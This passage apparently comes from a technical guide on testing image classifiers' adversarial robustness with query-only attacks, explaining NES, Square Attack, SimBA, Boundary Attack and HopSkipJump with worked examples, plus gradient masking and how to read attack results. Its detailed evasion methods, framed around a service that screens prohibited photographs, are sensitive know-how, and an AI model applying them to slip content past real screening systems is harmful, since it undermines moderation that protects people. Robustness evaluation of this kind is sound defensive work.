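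In the second task, the data lie on two spheres with the same centre in d dimensions, and the model is a small neural network. Głuch and Urbanke argue that the attacker needs a number of queries at least proportional to d. They prove this for a simplified version of the network's errors and conjecture that it holds for the real network. They expect about d² queries to be enough.

Another theorem links query complexity to ordinary accuracy, provided that no point near the data is much more likely to be misclassified than average. Suppose a model is wrong on one ordinary input in 1,000 and on half of all inputs under the best attack. In the defender's best case, the theorem guarantees that the attacker needs at least 8 queries in total. A guarantee of 1,000 queries would require an ordinary error rate of around 1 in 2^1000.

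Głuch and Urbanke also describe a randomised defence that can be added to any such model and at most doubles the ordinary error rate. However, its guaranteed number of queries is proportional to the distance between the classes divided by √d times the perturbation limit. For an image with 150,528 values, √d is 388, so the guarantee is useful only if the permitted change is far smaller than 1/388 of the distance between the classes.

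All of these results concern tasks with two cleanly separated classes, label-only answers and an l2 limit, so an author can't use them to estimate how many queries a photograph classifier would withstand. They do show that hiding a model can protect it from an attacker with few queries even where a white-box attacker would succeed, and that how much it helps depends on how the model learns.

### What success and failure show

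A successful attack proves that the target model is not robust on that image at that limit, however the attacker found the altered file. Each success therefore lowers the upper bound on the model's true robustness.

In the laboratory's test, attack A succeeded on 38 of the 500 correctly flagged photographs, so the service can be robust on at most 462 of them, or 92.4%. Suppose the maker supplies the weights, and a white-box attack succeeds on 120 photographs, including 30 of the 38. Together, the two attacks succeed on 128 photographs, which lowers the upper bound to 372, or 74.4%. Further attacks could lower this bound but not raise it.

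The maker's claim covers only attackers who have 1,000 queries and no access to the model. The 120 white-box successes prove that adversarial examples exist for those photographs, but they do not refute the claim because they do not show that such an attacker would find them. Attack A's 38 successes are evidence against both the claim and the service's robustness in general.

A failed attack proves much less than a successful one. A limit of 4 steps gives each colour value nine permitted settings, unless it is close to the darkest or brightest level. Even at the classifier's input size of 224 by 224 pixels, the number of permitted versions of one photograph has more than 143,000 digits, and the attacker tries 1,000 of them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives a simpler example. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials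 have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. An attack searches far better than random trials, but it can also miss failures that exist.

Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, study whether a customer could certify a classifier through queries alone. One query per labelled image is enough to estimate ordinary accuracy, but checking whether any permitted change would flip the label can take many more. They find that a finite number of queries is enough for some kinds of classifier, while no finite number is enough for others, including some simple ones. For example, suppose a classifier labels every number "flagged" except those in one narrow interval. A tester who knows neither where the interval is nor how narrow it might be can miss it with any finite number of queries.

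Most query-only attacks also don't guarantee finding an adversarial example when one exists. *Contract And Conquer* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2026) proposes an attack that does, under certain assumptions. The attack collects the target model's answers on about 300 images, the one under attack and others close to it, and trains a surrogate model to reproduce those answers. It then attacks the surrogate with white-box methods and submits the resulting image to the target. If the target is not fooled, the attack adds the image and the target's answer to the training data, narrows the search to the area around that image, and repeats. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, this process succeeds within a fixed number of rounds.

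The proof assumes that the surrogate fits all the answers with some confidence and that the attack on the surrogate succeeds in each round. These assumptions cannot all hold if the target has no adversarial example within the limit. If the attack fails, the tester still has to work out whether the target is robust or an assumption did not hold. The completed screening claim would rule out this attack anyway, because its queries on other photographs count as preparation.

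A failed attack can still support the narrower conclusion that an attacker with these methods and this budget did not succeed on these images. That conclusion is more useful if the tester tried several different attacks, tuned them and adapted them to the system. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works.

### When a query-only attack beats a white-box attack

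Gradient masking makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Suppose a classifier first rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16. A tiny change to a value almost never changes the rounded result, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and a white-box attack that follows it stays at its starting point. Yet an attacker allowed to change values by 8 steps can push almost every value to a neighbouring multiple. The model would look robust in the test because the attack had no usable gradient.

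*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can obscure its gradients. It can contain a step with no correct gradient, such as rounding. It can behave randomly, so that a gradient from one run is wrong for the next. Or it can pass the image through so many stages that the gradient becomes extremely small or extremely large.

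To handle rounding, the attacker runs the real system forwards but calculates the gradient as if the rounding step had returned its input unchanged. To handle randomness, the attacker averages gradients over many runs. To handle long chains of stages, the attacker rewrites the problem in variables that avoid the chain.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 machine learning conference, all claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven depended on obfuscated gradients. Their new attacks reduced accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six of these and to 55% for the seventh.

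Comparing a white-box attack with a query-only attack can reveal that the white-box attack is too weak. A white-box attacker can do everything a query-only attacker can by running the model and ignoring the weights, so the best white-box attack must succeed at least as often as the best query-only attack. If the query-only attack succeeds more often in a test, the white-box attack was not the best available, and the tester should fix it before reporting its result.

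Andriushchenko and colleagues used an l2 limit of 2.5 to attack a handwritten-digit classifier trained to resist l-infinity changes. Their white-box attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps along the gradient and pulls the image back within the limit.

| Attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| PGD, one run | 69.2% |
| PGD, best of 10 runs | 51.3% |
| PGD, best of 100 runs | 36.0% |
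| Square Attack, one run | 2.4% |

A tester who had stopped at PGD would have reported that the model's accuracy under attack was about a third or more, when it was actually at most 2.4%.

The comparison is fair only if both attacks use the same images, limit and success condition, and target the same system. If the white-box tester attacked the classifier alone and the query-only tester attacked the whole screening service, a fault in the file decoder could explain a difference in their results.

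A white-box attack can outperform a query-only attack despite masking if the query-only attack is weak. On the same digit model, a query-only attack called SignHunter left accuracy at 94.9%. A tester who had compared only SignHunter with PGD would have found that PGD was stronger, as expected, and missed the masking. The choice of data also affects which attack is stronger. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020) found that against most defences, Square Attack was weaker than 500 steps of PGD on two sets of colour images but stronger on handwritten digits.

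Masking also affects some query-only attacks. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) describes black-box attacks as unaffected by masking because they have no access to gradients. But SPSA, the attack it uses for comparison, estimates the gradient from the scores, and Andriushchenko and colleagues warn that masking can mislead attacks that estimate gradients from small differences. In the rounding example, raising a value by one step changes the rounded result for only about one value in sixteen. Distorted scores can also mislead an attack, and *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) notes that a form of masking can neutralise score-based attacks. For this comparison, a tester should therefore include an attack that does not estimate gradients.

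Athalye and colleagues list four other warning signs:

- A single-step attack beats one that takes many steps.
- An attack with no perturbation limit fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
- A much larger limit does not raise the success rate.

They caution that the signs may not reveal every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) objects that researchers had nevertheless begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test. A defence that shows none of them may still depend on masking, particularly if it adds random noise inside the network.

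### Whether to rely on secret weights

Most people who attack an online service will never see its model's weights, so a maker could reasonably object to a verdict that depends on a white-box tester's access to them. *Beware the Black-Box* cites the view that a label-only attacker is the more practical one to consider. The German Federal Office for Information Security's *Security of AI-Systems* (2022) rates risk lower when access is limited. It lists a limited number of queries as an example of medium risk and unlimited queries as an example of high risk, and it rates a system that returns its full output as riskier than one that returns a simplified answer.

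Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography dating to 1883, holds that a system should remain secure even if the attacker knows how it works, as long as a small secret such as a key stays hidden. Carlini and colleagues apply it to adversarial examples and argue that a defender cannot reasonably expect the design of a defence to stay secret, even from a black-box attacker.

A defense may rely on a secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it through queries. Fresh random numbers for each query meet both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

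A classifier's weights do not meet these conditions well. Replacing them means training a new model, which can be expensive, and adversarial examples made for the old model may also fool the new one. An attacker also may not need the exact weights if a surrogate trained on the classifier's outputs is close enough.

In *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020), Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, from the same German office, take a similar position from an IT security perspective. They regard a white-box analysis as a worst-case estimate and recommend assuming that as little as possible is secret. They add that testers have often applied white-box attacks incorrectly, so the analysis needs extra checks. A worst-case estimate does not show how likely the worst case is. They also consider how much effort an attack takes, because a sensible attacker will choose an easier route if there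 is one.

The two positions conflict less if the specification separates the weights from the design. The screening claim already leaves it to the hosting company to keep the weights secret, but the tester should still know what kind of defence the service uses and that it shrinks pictures by averaging 4-by-4 blocks of pixels. An attack that exploits the averaging then counts against the claim, even if today's attackers would have to guess how the service works.

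The Federal Office for Information Security recommends evaluating both a white-box attacker and one with no prior knowledge, partly because attackers often learn more about a system over time. It describes the two results as upper and lower bounds on resilience. Strictly, neither test gives a lower bound, because a better attack could worsen either result. The maker can still compare the two results to see how much worse they could become if the weights leaked. In the example, attack A succeeded on 7.6% of photographs, while an attacker with the weights could use both attacks and succeed on at least 25.6%.

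### Testing only the outputs of a model the tester holds

A laboratory that holds the model can still run a query-only test if it limits the information the attack uses. It can place the model behind a small program that accepts an image, returns only the answer the claim allows, counts each query and stops after 1,000 queries. The attack software communicates with that program and cannot read the weights.

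Testing a local copy avoids rate limits and keeps thousands of prohibited photographs away from the live service. The laboratory can also run many attacks at once and repeat them exactly. But the copy must include the same decoding, shrinking, recompression and decision rule as the service. The laboratory should submit a sample of ordinary and altered files to both and check that the results match.

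Knowledge of the weights can still affect a query-only test through the tester's choices. If the tester runs a white-box attack first and uses its results to choose a starting image or tune the query-only attack, the simulated attacker has more knowledge than the attacker described in the claim. The laboratory can prevent this by tuning the attack on public models and fixing its settings before anyone examines the target, or by assigning the two tests to different people.

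Once the query-only results are final, the laboratory can use the weights to examine the failures. In the example, attack A failed on 462 photographs, and the white-box attack succeeded on 90 of those. Each of these 90 therefore had an adversarial example within the limit that a better search might have found. For the other 372, neither attack found one, so the laboratory cannot say whether one exists.

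## Running the attack when the system returns scores

Suppose the photograph-screening service returned a score with each answer, such as "flagged, 0.93". The tester could see that one alteration lowered the score to 0.91 and another raised it to 0.94. If the scores for "flagged" and "permitted" add up to 1, the margin of the original photograph is 0.93 − 0.07 = 0.86, and the tester has to bring the margin below zero without exceeding the perturbation limit.

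Javeri and colleagues describe two common ways to use the scores. The attacker can estimate the gradient from differences between scores and step along it, or make random changes to the image and keep those that help. Either approach can fail if the system deliberately alters its scores, as in the defence Fu and colleagues propose.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation, 2017) estimates the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time, then uses the estimate in place of the true gradient in Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack. This is very slow for a photograph with 150,528 values. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) estimates that earlier targeted attacks needed millions of queries against classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

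Their own attack changes every pixel at once. It uses natural evolution strategies (NES), a general method for optimising a function without access to its gradient. The attacker draws n random patterns u_1 to u_n, each with one normally distributed number for every value in the image. For each pattern, the attacker submits one image with a little of the pattern added and one with the same amount subtracted. The estimated gradient is

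g = (1 / 2nσ) × Σ [L(x + σu_i) − L(x − σu_i)] u_i

where σ sets the size of the test changes and the sum runs over all n patterns. If adding a pattern lowers the margin and subtracting it raises the margin, the bracket is negative, so a step against g adds some of that pattern to the image. Working in pairs makes the estimate less noisy, because whatever the two margins have in common cancels out.

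The attacker then moves every value by the same amount η, in the direction that should lower the margin:

x_new = clip(x − η × sign(g))

The clip function projects the image back inside the perturbation limit. It resets any value that has moved more than ε from the original to exactly ε away, and any value below 0 or above 1 to that bound. The attacker then repeats the estimate and the step from the new image. Ilyas and colleagues also use momentum, which carries part of the previous steps' direction into the next one. They apply the method to raise the probability of a chosen target class, but the estimate works the same way.

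Each estimate takes 2n queries. With n = 50 patterns and one query to check the result of each step, a budget of 1,000 queries allows nine steps.

Fifty patterns capture very little of a gradient with 150,528 entries. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient would be only about 0.02, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. That is still about seven times the typical figure for a single random pattern, and the cosine is positive, so small steps based on the estimate lower the margin on average. Ilyas and colleagues report that NES needs 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation attacks such as ZOO.

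### A worked example with two pixels

In a simple example, an image has only two pixel values, a and b, and its margin is L = 0.5 − 2a + b. The tester doesn't know this formula and sees only the margin of each submitted image. The original image has a = b = 0.2, so its margin is 0.3. The tester may change each pixel value by at most 0.15 (the l-infinity limit).

To keep the arithmetic simple, the tester uses the two axes as patterns instead of random ones, with σ = 0.1.

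| Query | a | b | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: a up | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2: a down | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 3: b up | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 4: b down | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 5: after the step | 0.35 | 0.05 | −0.15 |

The first pair differs by 0.10 − 0.50 = −0.40 and the second by 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20. Dividing both by 2nσ = 0.4 gives g = (−1, 0.5), which is proportional to the true gradient (−2, 1). The step uses only the signs, so the difference in size doesn't matter. A step of 0.15 against g raises a to 0.35 and lowers b to 0.05. The step is within the limit, and on the fifth query the margin is −0.15 and the label is wrong.

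A random pattern takes fewer queries but gives the tester less information. Suppose the tester draws the pattern (1, 1) and submits (0.3, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.1), which have margins of 0.2 and 0.4. The estimate is (−1, −1), and the step raises both values to 0.35. The margin falls to 0.15 after two queries, but b has moved the wrong way, which a later pattern can correct.

Under a limit of 0.05, the projection would bring the step back to (0.25, 0.15), where the margin is still 0.15. No permitted image has a lower margin, so every attack would fail. This image has an adversarial example only if the limit is above 0.1.

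### Keeping random changes that help

Random search avoids estimating a gradient. SimBA, which Guo and colleagues introduced in 2019, works through a set of orthogonal patterns, such as single pixels or waves. It adds a small amount of each pattern to the image and keeps the change if the probability of the true class falls. If not, it tries subtracting the same amount. Tariolle and Yger (2026) found in *Opportunistic Target Selection* that SimBA uses 1.4 to 1.5 queries per pattern on average.

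SimBA's rule depends only on the true class's score, so it can accept a change that raises the margin. Suppose an image scores 0.50 for cat, its true class, 0.40 for dog and 0.10 spread over many other classes, and a change takes them to 0.46, 0.32 and 0.22. SimBA keeps the change because the cat score fell, although the margin rose from 0.10 to 0.14. This can't happen with only two classes, because lowering one score raises the other.

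Andriushchenko and colleagues point out two further weaknesses of SimBA. Its steps are small, so it uses up the permitted change slowly. Each pattern is also at right angles to the earlier ones, so a later step can't undo a bad one.

Their own Square Attack keeps a change only if it lowers the margin, and its perturbation is close to the maximum allowed size from the start. Under an l-infinity limit, it works as follows.

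1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, move each colour up or down by the full ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour, choose at random whether to set all the values in the square to ε above the original or ε below it.
3. Submit the image. Keep the new square if the margin is lower than the best so far, and otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat with squares that shrink on a fixed schedule, until the label is wrong or the queries run out.

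In the two-pixel example with a limit of 0.15, each value can only be 0.05 or 0.35. Suppose the random start is (0.35, 0.35), with a margin of 0.15. Switching a to 0.05 raises the margin to 0.75, so the attacker discards that change. Switching b to 0.05 lowers the margin to −0.15, so the attack succeeds on its third query.

The size of the squares depends on the query budget. For 10,000 queries, Andriushchenko and colleagues halve the share of the image that each square covers after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 iterations. If the first squares cover 5% of a 224 by 224 pixel image, they are 50 pixels wide, and the last ones are 3 pixels wide. For a different budget, the tester has to rescale the schedule. A tester who runs the 10,000-query schedule and stops at 1,000 would still be trying squares 18 pixels wide and would never reach the fine adjustments, so the success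 rate could be lower than that of an attack scheduled for 1,000 queries.

An attack can fool the classifier on some images before it uses any feedback. When Suya and colleagues ran Square Attack on Inception v3, the first query fooled the model on about 35% of images. A tester should count these images separately, because they show that the model is sensitive to noise but are little evidence of how well the attack searches.

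### Why square patches suit convolutional networks

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image. Each filter computes a weighted sum of the pixels in a window, often 3 by 3. A compact patch of changed pixels fills many of these windows, while scattered changes touch many without filling any. A 10 by 10 square contains 64 complete 3 by 3 windows, a 20 by 5 rectangle with the same area contains 54, and a line one pixel wide contains none.

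Within the square, all the values of one colour move in the same direction, so they don't cancel at random inside a filter's window. An edge-detecting filter responds little to this uniform change, but it does respond to the square's border. Andriushchenko and colleagues designed the patches with convolutional filters in mind, and observed that networks are particularly sensitive to patches with a single sign per colour.

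Earlier attacks also changed images in blocks, but on a fixed grid. SignHunter, for example, switches blocks between +ε and −ε on a coarse grid, keeps the changes that help, and then repeats the search on a finer grid. Square Attack can put a patch anywhere in the image. In untargeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers, it needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than SignHunter.

An l2 limit requires a different kind of patch because it applies to the combined change across all pixels. The l2 version of Square Attack picks two windows, removes the change in one and enlarges the change in the other by as much as that removal allows. If the two windows hold changes of l2 size 0.6 and 0.8, removing the first lets the second grow to √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1.0 while the total stays the same. The new patch has two centres with opposite signs and fades away from them, to imitate the concentrated changes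 that successful l2 attacks tend to produce.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, random search approaches a point where the gradient is zero. Such a point need not be an adversarial example, and one of the assumptions doesn't directly hold for the square patches, so the evidence that the attack works comes from its experimental results.

### When the system returns only a few scores

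A service that returns scores for only the k most likely classes hardly hinders an untargeted attack, because the true class has the highest score until the attack succeeds, so the service returns its score. If the service returns at least two scores, the attacker can compute the margin between the top two. If it returns only one, the attacker can try to lower that score, as SimBA does. Suya and colleagues conclude that attackers can apply most full-score attacks directly in this untargeted setting.

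A targeted attack is harder, because the target class usually isn't in the list at the start. Ilyas and colleagues solve this by starting from a photograph of the target class and moving it towards the original. Suppose the original shows a dog and the target class is "cat". The attacker starts with a photograph of a cat, so "cat" is in the list, and then alternates between two operations:

- tighten the perturbation limit around the dog photograph as far as possible while "cat" stays in the list;
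- use NES to raise the score for "cat" within that limit.

If a pixel value is 0.20 in the dog photograph and 0.90 in the cat photograph, a limit of 0.50 lowers it to 0.70, and a limit of 0.40 lowers it to 0.60. When a step would remove "cat" from the list, the attacker halves the step. If even a very small step fails, the attacker loosens the limit again and tightens it more gradually. The attack ends when the image is within the final limit and "cat" has the highest score.

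This approach needed many more queries when the system hid some or all of its scores. Juuti, Atli and Asokan (2019), in *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient*, give approximate median query counts from the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues. A targeted attack took about 10,000 queries with all the scores, 50,000 with only the top score and 2.7 million with only the label.

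These figures suggest that seeing a single score helps an attacker a great deal, but label-only attacks have improved since then. In the top-score experiment of Suya and colleagues, which allowed up to 100,000 queries, the label-only attack SignFlip mostly beat both NES and an adapted Square Attack. SignFlip keeps the target class as the top prediction throughout. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack by starting it from an image of the target class, as in the NES attack. The NES attack tightens its limit on the image change only after its loss passes a fixed threshold. This rule made the adapted Square Attack less effective, so they replaced the fixed threshold with one that starts at 1 and halves whenever ten attempts in a row fail to produce a useful image with a smaller change.

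The adapted attack succeeded on more than 30% of images. Suya and colleagues also tried to use the score in label-only attacks, but their preliminary experiments suggest this is not easy.

### The attacks on Google Cloud Vision

Ilyas and colleagues used their partial-score method for what they describe as the first targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that labels images. At the time, the service distinguished several thousand classes but published no list of them. It returned a varying number of classes per image, at most ten. Its confidence scores didn't add up to 1, so the attacker couldn't read them as probabilities. The attacker could still see whether a score rose or fell.

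According to Juuti and colleagues, this attack took place in December 2017 and used an l-infinity limit of 25.5/255, about three times the common benchmark limit of 8/255. They estimate that it needed about 170 gradient estimates, or about 20,000 queries, for the one sample image they considered. Their own attack on the service needed about 500 queries.

Juuti and colleagues estimated the gradient using a group of publicly available classifiers as surrogates, while the earlier attack used no surrogates. Google had also retrained its model in the meantime, and by March 2019 the earlier sample image no longer fooled it. The two attacks therefore differed in what the attacker knew and possibly in how hard the model was to fool, so the fortyfold difference doesn't measure an improvement in query-only search.

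Neither number applies to the service today, and nobody appears to have publicly repeated either attack on the current version. In 2023, Suya and colleagues still considered partial scores the most likely output of a commercial service. They noted that Google drew its labels from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and that another provider, Clarifai, returned scores for at most 200 classes. A provider can change the model or the output at any time, so the tester should record what the service returns during the test, including how it rounds the scores.

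### Comparing attacks that have the same knowledge

The Google example shows that a new attack can look better than an old one because it is given more to start with. ODS-RGF, a surrogate-assisted method, likewise looked better than Square Attack until Suya and colleagues gave both attacks the same surrogates. Their stronger baseline tried the surrogates' adversarial examples first, an idea that had been published before ODS-RGF.

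The problem can also arise when the comparison omits the older attack. *GRAPE* (Suwandi and Yin, 2026) uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the answers received so far and uses it to choose the next query. It first makes queries that improve its estimate of the gradient, then moves in the direction with the largest expected fall. It needed an average of 216 queries for handwritten digits and 341 for CIFAR-10, compared with 719 and 1,123 for the best competing method.

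The experiment compared GRAPE with a simple random search and seven other versions of Bayesian optimisation, but not with Square Attack or NES. The images were small, and the l-infinity limits were 0.3 and 0.2, both more than six times 8/255. The results show that GRAPE improves on other Bayesian methods for this task, but they give no reason to choose it over Square Attack for photographs. Suya and colleagues warn that Bayesian attacks in general can do well with few queries but eventually become extremely slow, because the statistical model grows with every answer.

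A benchmark that runs many attacks under the same conditions is a better guide. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) implemented 29 query-based attacks and tested them on CIFAR-10 and on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. It measured the success rate and the average and median number of queries, which can rank attacks differently. Among score-based attacks, Square Attack was the best random search, and SignHunter was the best of those that estimate the gradient or its signs. Two attacks that also use surrogate models, MCG and PRGF, did better than either, with MCG slightly ahead.

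The overall ranking again mixes attackers with different knowledge. MCG's first place is irrelevant to a claim that excludes surrogate models, and Square Attack is the natural baseline in that case. If the claim allows surrogates, testing with Square Attack alone doesn't measure the attacker's full strength.

The benchmark is less useful for predicting how a particular model will perform. Zheng and colleagues found that ViT-B/16, a transformer, withstood query attacks better than ResNet-50. But in Tariolle and Yger's tests, one version of Square Attack succeeded on all 100 images against ViT-B/16 and on only 81 against ResNet-50. Different settings or trained weights could explain the disagreement, so a tester shouldn't infer a system's resistance from its architecture.

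### Choosing and tuning an attack

Square Attack, which doesn't estimate gradients, is a sensible first choice for an untargeted attack under a fixed l-infinity limit. Suya and colleagues note that such methods tend to work better under a fixed limit, while gradient estimation works better when the attacker wants the smallest possible change. Methods that don't estimate gradients also work on systems that aren't differentiable.

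The choice of which score to lower can matter as much as the choice of attack. Tariolle and Yger compared versions of Square Attack on ResNet-50 with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and a limit of 15,000 queries. The attack succeeded on 85.0% of images when it kept every change that lowered the true class's probability, and on 98.7% when it kept changes that lowered the margin between the true class and the highest-scoring wrong class. They attribute the gap to what they call class drift. An attack that only lowers the true class's score doesn't favour any particular wrong class, so the freed probability spreads over many of them.

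Their remedy is to choose a target class during an untargeted attack. The attack runs normally for a few steps, checks which wrong class has the highest score, and then tries to raise that score until the label changes. This brought the 85.0% version up to 98.0%. With 10,000 iterations, it raised SimBA's success on ResNet-50 from 43% to 70%. The timing of the switch made no significant difference between the 5th and the 500th step. Targeting the runner-up class on the unaltered image worked almost as well.

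Success depended heavily on the choice of target. When the target was a random wrong class, SimBA's success rate fell to 14%, and the rate for Square Attack without the margin fell from 81% to 53%.

The technique did not improve Square Attack with the margin, because the margin is already measured against the highest-scoring wrong class at every step. It also didn't help Bandits, an attack that estimates gradients, whose success rate fell from 49% to 41% on one model. These results come from classifiers with 1,000 classes, and drift may matter less when there are fewer. The screening service has two classes, so there is only one possible target.

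An attacker who sees all the probabilities can compute the margin without seeing the logits, because the difference between any two logits equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. For the photograph of a cat that scores 0.70 for cat and 0.20 for dog, the difference is ln 0.70 − ln 0.20, or about 1.25. Tariolle and Yger argue that an attacker can't always switch to the margin because it requires the logits, but that objection doesn't apply when the system returns all the probabilities. Choosing a target is therefore most useful when the attack software follows the score of a single class and the tester doesn't want to rewrite it.

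Margin loss may be weaker than cross-entropy when the attacker has a target class from the beginning. *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) uses a targeted Square Attack with a margin loss, and notes that cross-entropy could make the attack stronger. With cross-entropy, the attacker tries to raise the logarithm of the target class's probability. This plausibly helps because that probability depends on the scores of all classes, while the margin compares the target only with the highest-scoring other class. A tester should try both losses on a public model before the evaluation.

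Rounding can hide progress from any of these attacks. Suppose a two-class model's logit for "flagged" is 12 higher than its other logit, which gives a probability of 0.999994. An alteration that reduces this lead to 11 lowers the probability to 0.999983. A service that rounds to four decimal places returns 1.0000 both times, so NES detects no difference and Square Attack discards a useful change. Larger test changes can reveal a difference, and the tester can find a suitable size by trying several on a public model with its scores rounded in the same way.

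When an attack either succeeds early or fails for the whole run on most images, the tester is likely to learn more from a different attack than from a longer run of the same one. Tariolle and Yger also attacked two models trained to resist adversarial examples. On the ResNet-50 version, the attack succeeded after the first 100 steps on only 9 or 10 of the 50 images. On the rest, it either succeeded within 100 steps or had still failed at the end.

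If the claim allows surrogate models, the tester can start with the method that needs the fewest queries and switch to one that needs more only for images on which the first fails. Juuti and colleagues found that an attacker who switched methods this way, with access to only partial scores, reached 94% success in targeted attacks on Inception v3, using 13,219 queries on average.

If a screening service returned scores, the tester could use public surrogates to make ten versions of each photograph, submit those first, and then use the remaining 990 queries for Square Attack, with its schedule set to 990. The starting stripes would need to be four pixels wide and aligned with the 4 by 4 blocks that the service averages. Stripes one pixel wide would partly cancel when averaged, typically leaving a change of about two steps instead of four.

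## Running the attack when the system returns only a label

The screening service returns "flagged" whether the hidden score is 0.93 or 0.91. The label gives the sign of the margin but not its size, so the tester can't tell whether an alteration helped or hurt.

The exception is near the decision boundary, where the margin is zero and the label is about to flip. As Chen and Gu (2020) point out in *RayS*, this is the only place where an attacker can learn anything from tiny changes. The original photograph is usually some distance from the boundary, so most label-only attacks start from a different image. They take one that the model already gets wrong, even if it looks nothing like the original, and shrink the difference while keeping the answer wrong. Zheng and colleagues write the goal as

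minimise D(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ y

where x is the original image, y its true label, x′ the altered image, f(x′) the label the model returns and D the distance. In a targeted attack, the condition is that f(x′) equals the target class. The attack succeeds once the distance is within the perturbation limit. Score-based attacks usually work the other way round: they stay within the limit and try to make the answer wrong.

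### Finding the boundary by halving

Suppose a misclassified starting image is 16 units from the original, and the tester can blend the two in any proportion. The label flips 5.3 units from the original on the line between them, but the tester doesn't know this distance. Binary search finds the flip point by repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining interval.

| Query | Distance tested | Answer | Remaining interval |
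|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | Wrong | 0 to 8 |
| 2 | 4 | Right | 4 to 8 |
| 3 | 6 | Wrong | 4 to 6 |
| 4 | 5 | Right | 5 to 6 |
| 5 | 5.5 | Wrong | 5 to 5.5 |
| 6 | 5.25 | Right | 5.25 to 5.5 |
| 7 | 5.375 | Wrong | 5.25 to 5.375 |
| 8 | 5.3125 | Wrong | 5.25 to 5.3125 |

Eight halvings reduce an interval of 16 to 16/2⁸ = 0.0625. The tester keeps the image at 5.3125 because the model misclassifies it.

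From these eight queries, the tester learns how far away the boundary is along this line, but not whether another line would reach it sooner. If the line crosses the boundary several times, the search finds one crossing, not necessarily the nearest. Label-only attacks differ mainly in how they look for a better line.

### Boundary Attack

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced Boundary Attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. It takes a random walk along the model's decision boundary. An untargeted attack starts from an image of random pixels that the model gets wrong, and a targeted attack starts from a photograph of the target class.

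At each step, the attacker uses a random pattern to change the current image while keeping it the same distance from the original, then queries the system. If the label is still wrong, the attacker moves the image slightly closer to the original and queries again. The attacker keeps each change only if the label stays wrong.

The attacker also uses the answers to set the step sizes. If the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of the sideways step, about half of these steps should stay on the wrong side. If far fewer do, the steps are too long, so the attacker shortens them. The attacker adjusts the inward step in a similar way, and the attack has converged when that step has shrunk almost to zero.

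The method finds very small changes, but slowly. On ResNet-50, it needed an average of 1.2 million queries per image to converge. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack needed 16,000 forward passes and as many backward passes, and its median squared change was about twice as large. An attacker who only needs the change to be hard to see can stop much sooner. In one targeted example, the model still labeled the image "Dalmatian" after about 10,000 queries, although people would clearly see a cat.

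Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial models from Clarifai, one for brands and one for celebrities, using only the top name each returned. Some images needed changes no larger than those on public models, but most needed larger ones, which sometimes left slightly visible noise.

### HopSkipJump

Boundary Attack discards every move that makes the classifier return the correct label again. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses those results too, because they show which directions lead back across the boundary. Each round has three steps.

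1. Use binary search to bring the current image to the boundary, stopping just on the wrong side.
2. Add small random patterns to that image, submit each result, and estimate from the answers which direction leads further into the wrong side.
3. Step in that direction, halving the step until the answer is wrong, then start the next round.

The direction estimate is

g = (1/B) × Σ φ(x_t + δu_b) u_b

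where x_t is the boundary image in round t, u_1 to u_B are random patterns of length 1, and δ sets the size of the test changes. The function φ is +1 if the model gets the image wrong and −1 if it gets it right. The sum therefore adds the patterns that keep the answer wrong and subtracts those that correct it. NES weights each pattern by a difference in scores, while HopSkipJump has only these two values.

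Because the binary search stops slightly on the wrong side, more than half of the answers may be wrong. The attack corrects for this by subtracting the average answer φ̄:

g = (1/(B − 1)) × Σ [φ(x_t + δu_b) − φ̄] u_b

If 70 of 100 answers are wrong, φ̄ is 0.4, so each wrong answer has a weight of 0.6 and each right answer has a weight of −1.4. Subtracting φ̄ makes the estimate less noisy.

The two-pixel image from the previous section illustrates a full round of the attack. The margin is 0.5 − 2a + b, and the original image has a = b = 0.2. The tester starts from a misclassified image with a = 0.6 and b = 0.2.

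| Stage | a | b | Answer | l-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.20 | Wrong | 0.40 |
| After binary search | 0.35 | 0.20 | At the boundary | 0.15 |
| After the step | 0.50 | 0.05 | Wrong | 0.30 |
| After binary search | 0.30 | 0.10 | At the boundary | 0.10 |

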